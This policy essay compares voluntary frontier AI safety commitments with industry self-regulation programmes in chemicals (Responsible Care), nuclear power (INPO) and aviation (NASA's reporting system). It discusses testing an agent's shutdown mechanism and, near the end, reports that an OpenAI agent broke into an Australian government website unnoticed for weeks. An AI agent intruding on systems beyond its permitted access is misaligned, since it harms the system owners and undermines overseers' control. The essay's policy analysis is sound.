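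CeSIA is right about enforcement, because the text contains no penalty, no deadline and no body to check compliance. Its strongest clause, on compliance with official safety standards, depends on the law in each country. In France that law includes the AI Act, but Britain still has no frontier AI law. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had also already made stricter promises on outside testing and incident reports than the Paris ones when they signed the EU code.

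### A test result, an answer and a promise

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a developer could stop an agent that had begun to break into a hospital's network. Under the Paris Call, the developer has promised to have a shutdown mechanism. The reader can hold the developer to that promise but has no evidence that the mechanism exists. In the G7 questionnaire, the developer could explain in its own words how the shutdown system is meant to work, including who may order a shutdown and how staff practise it.

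An outside test, like those in the Singapore pilot, could show whether the shutdown mechanism works. Testers might run the agent in a closed network, order a shutdown 50 times and record how long each one took. The developer would find it hard to explain away a failure. But the test would not show whether a manager would give the order just before a product launch, and the result might not hold for the next version of the agent.

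Test results are therefore the best of the three as a basis for rules, provided outsiders can see the method. The Paris Call's most useful promise may be to publish findings in a comparable format, which could give legislators in small countries evidence they cannot afford to produce. The declaration gives a role in this work to an international network of government testing bodies. Singapore and Japan had already published a joint testing report under that network in early 2025.

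By early December 2026, less than a month after the signing, no law or official standard was known to have drawn on the Paris Call. The British proposal for inspection powers and the EU's duties both came before it. The next opportunity may be the G20, a larger group that includes the United States and China. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20's 2027 meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). It would need to persuade both countries, whose companies build most of the leading models.

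## Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Joint AI programmes are only a few years old, so nobody can yet know whether they make companies safer in the long run. American chemical makers, nuclear utilities and pilots have had voluntary safety programmes for 37 to 50 years. Their record helps show when such programmes improve conduct and when they mainly hold off regulation.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry's pollution

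In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry as a whole fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

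Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which listed over 100 management practices for matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. Each year they assessed their own progress, and the chief executive signed the result. The codes listed areas to work on but didn't specify how much a company had to achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could meet by using less paper in its offices. Members didn't need an outsider to check their assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

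King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that factories have had to report since 1987, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

Members tended to be larger and to make dirtier products, so comparing total emissions would have been unfair. King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amounts at which a company must report a spill. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of product and each year, they then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

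predicted emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A facility's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions. A falling score meant the facility was improving faster than others of its kind.

Firms that were dirty for their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. But when King and Lenox looked only at what changed as firms joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that the programme slowed that improvement.

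The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

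Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticised the earlier study because few plants had changed membership status and its output data were unreliable. They extended the period to 2001 and corrected for the kind of firm that chooses to join. They still found no reduction in pollution at members' plants compared with similar non-member plants, and some of their estimates showed an increase.

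*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. The two estimates differ more than fourfold, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

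One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion stops production, injures staff and makes the news, while routine emissions do a company little harm. If so, Responsible Care helped most where members already had strong reasons to improve.

### Certification by outsiders

The trade association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, later added the outside checks its critics wanted. Certification became mandatory in 2005. According to Quality Digest, members had to have an outside body certify both their headquarters and their facilities, and to report performance data that the association would publish for each company.

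Andrew King took some credit for this change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry first resisted his and Lenox's findings, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline members. He found the early results encouraging because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

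Later studies were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on their number or severity.

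The audits may have had some effect, but these results give reason to doubt that an audit changes behaviour by itself. The certifiers checked whether a company's management system met the programme's specification. A plant could have an excellent system for setting targets and still set easy ones. The AI audits promised in the White House accord have the same weakness, because each developer writes the standards that its auditor will apply.

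The American Chemistry Council still publicises the outside reviews. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut is due to the programme.

Certification also gave the public no say. The association abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and a successor group in 2006, according to Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, by a former panel member. After seven years on the panel, he concluded that self-regulation can partly substitute for government regulation but leaves too much room for abuse.

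### How nuclear utilities police one another

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. Its founding chairman explained why: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

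He meant that an accident at the worst plant could force even the best one to close. Federal law also gave the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner must help pay the excess, up to a limit.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many team members work at other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches operators, examines maintenance and interviews staff. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and discusses the result with the company's chief executive.

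Chief executives learn how their plants' grades compare with those of their peers, so a bad grade can be embarrassing. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. If a company still does not improve, INPO can take its concerns to the board. In 1988, after operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were caught sleeping on duty, INPO sent a harsh assessment of the plant to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

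The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can inspect any plant and shut it down. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO (1994), called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO rarely needs to share its assessments with the NRC, because companies know that it can.

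Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. American plants became safer and more reliable in the following decades, but not all of this improvement can be attributed to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies also learned that well-run plants earned more money. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so members cannot be compared with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common obstacle to measuring the effects of such programmes in concentrated industries.

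INPO's critics object most to its secrecy. The NRC can read INPO's plant evaluations, but people who live near a reactor cannot. In the 1980s Critical Mass, a project of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on safety problems at plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed the agency to withhold them, reasoning that companies might stop volunteering information to the government if it became public.

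Supporters of secrecy argue that staff speak more openly to a visiting engineer if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy means outsiders have to trust both INPO and the NRC to act on what they know, and that trust is not always justified. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years despite peer evaluations and federal inspections.

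### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. A warning might have prevented the crash.

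In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of aviation errors. Many pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

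Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but nobody is hurt:

1. **Report.** The pilot sends NASA an account of the mistake within ten days.
2. **Follow-up.** An analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, reads it and may phone with questions.
3. **Removal of names.** NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it as proof of the report, and deletes other details that could identify the people involved.
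4. **Warning.** If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can correct it. The anonymous account may also go into a public database.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar or a controller and open a case. It can record a violation, but it will not normally fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional and did not show a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not prevent a private lawsuit.

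People have sent NASA about two million aviation safety reports, and NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but it cannot measure safety because pilots choose what to report. An increase may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them.

Voluntary aviation safety reports have had a clearer effect on day-to-day operations than on regulation. They can lead an airport to replace a confusing sign or an airline to rewrite a checklist without any new rule. The FAA and accident investigators also search the database of reports when they study a hazard. It is difficult to trace a particular safety rule to the reports, because voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is and regulators usually also have accident investigations to rely on.

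The clearest case of codification is the programme's own promise that the FAA will not use the reports for enforcement. The FAA wrote this promise into federal regulations, so officials cannot quietly drop it. The voluntary system supplements compulsory duties rather than replacing them. Airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, and the FAA still licenses pilots and approves aircraft designs.

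### Did these programmes hold off regulation?

Some evidence suggests that Responsible Care was meant to stave off regulation. King and Lenox report that the trade association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite researchers who used the association's once confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to prevent rules.

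Responsible Care did not stop all new regulation. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the programme began, and required chemical plants to match the emission controls of the cleanest plants of their type. Congress did not overhaul the main law on the safety of chemicals themselves until 2016. Responsible Care may have contributed to that delay, but so may the industry's ordinary lobbying and disagreement in Congress.

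Barnett and King found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others than before, and that this harm decreased once Responsible Care existed. The programme thus protected the industry's reputation while it was not making its members cut pollution any faster. Legislators who judged it by the industry's standing could easily have thought it was working better than it was.

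The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which modest voluntary programmes weakened demand for strict rules, support the same conclusion. Most strikingly, the effect held even for activists, recruited through the bird conservation group Audubon, who might have been expected to recognise a weak offer. Because the effect was strongest when an entire industry took part, INPO probably had more power to forestall regulation than Responsible Care did.

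The NRC's reliance on INPO delayed one rule. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training the staff of nuclear plants. In 1985 the agency issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes, instead of writing binding rules. Public Citizen sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had asked for mandatory requirements, and the NRC adopted a regulation in 1993.

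That regulation also shows that a voluntary programme can delay a rule and later become the basis for it. The industry had spent years developing its training methods through INPO, which delayed the rule by about eight years. The NRC then built the rule around the same approach and continued to accept INPO's accreditation. Without the lawsuit, the policy statement might have stayed in place much longer.

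### Conditions for effective self-regulation

The best general evidence on what makes companies keep their promises comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

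The first two findings are compatible because inspections and threats work differently. A company that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to behave well, while one that signs a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. This is a reason for caution about AI commitments made soon after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The finding about poor compliers is also discouraging, because the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to do so voluntarily.

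Four conditions recur across this research and the three industries:

| Condition | Evidence from older industries | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A credible regulator | The NRC can close a reactor that ignores INPO | The European Commission can fine companies and restrict models; UK AISI and CAISI cannot even demand access |
| Outside checks against a demanding standard | INPO grades plants on how they perform; certifying chemical companies' management systems had no measurable effect | Developers mostly choose their own evaluators and set much of the standard |
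| Shared exposure to one firm's failure | Reactor owners share the cost of a major accident | Developers share some damage to reputation but have no pooled insurance |
| Protection for those who report | Pilots have confidentiality and limited immunity | American law protects some sharing of cyber threats, and California protects some whistleblowers |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, involves few major companies. Five developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms can, and each has more to lose from a disaster at another. But most nuclear utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and sold electricity at regulated prices, so they could share a better maintenance method without losing customers. An AI developer that lets a rival's engineers inspect its models for two weeks may reveal its next product, and agreements between such close competitors also raise antitrust problems.

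Some recent proposals borrow from these industries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers that opted in would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Like INPO, the scheme would combine private expertise with public authority, but it would change the financial incentive. Nuclear companies police one another partly because they share the cost of an accident. Developers with less liability would have less reason to police one another, unless the government quickly withdrew the authority of careless certifiers.

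In June 2026, Anthropic proposed letting the government block AI models that fail their tests, using aviation as its precedent. Aviation regulators can rely on such tests because engineers understand fairly well how a wing will behave in flight, and an approved design stays in service for decades. Tests of AI models before release predict real use less reliably. Developers also replace models within months, so an inspection every two years, as in nuclear power, would miss several generations. Government approval would still have some value, but a model that passed would deserve less confidence than an approved aircraft, and regulators would need to keep checking it after release.

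Aviation's reporting system would also need some changes to work for AI. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually knows at once, while OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into an Australian government website. NASA's system protects individuals who admit mistakes, not the airlines that employ them. Its closest AI equivalent would let an engineer report a near miss to an agency with no power to punish, without first asking the company's lawyers.

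The law required every large factory to publish its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care. Without those figures, researchers could not have discovered that the programme was not reducing pollution. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. It would be impossible in AI today, because developers do not have to publish comparable figures on incidents or test results. California's anonymised incident summaries will not let anyone compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that did not.
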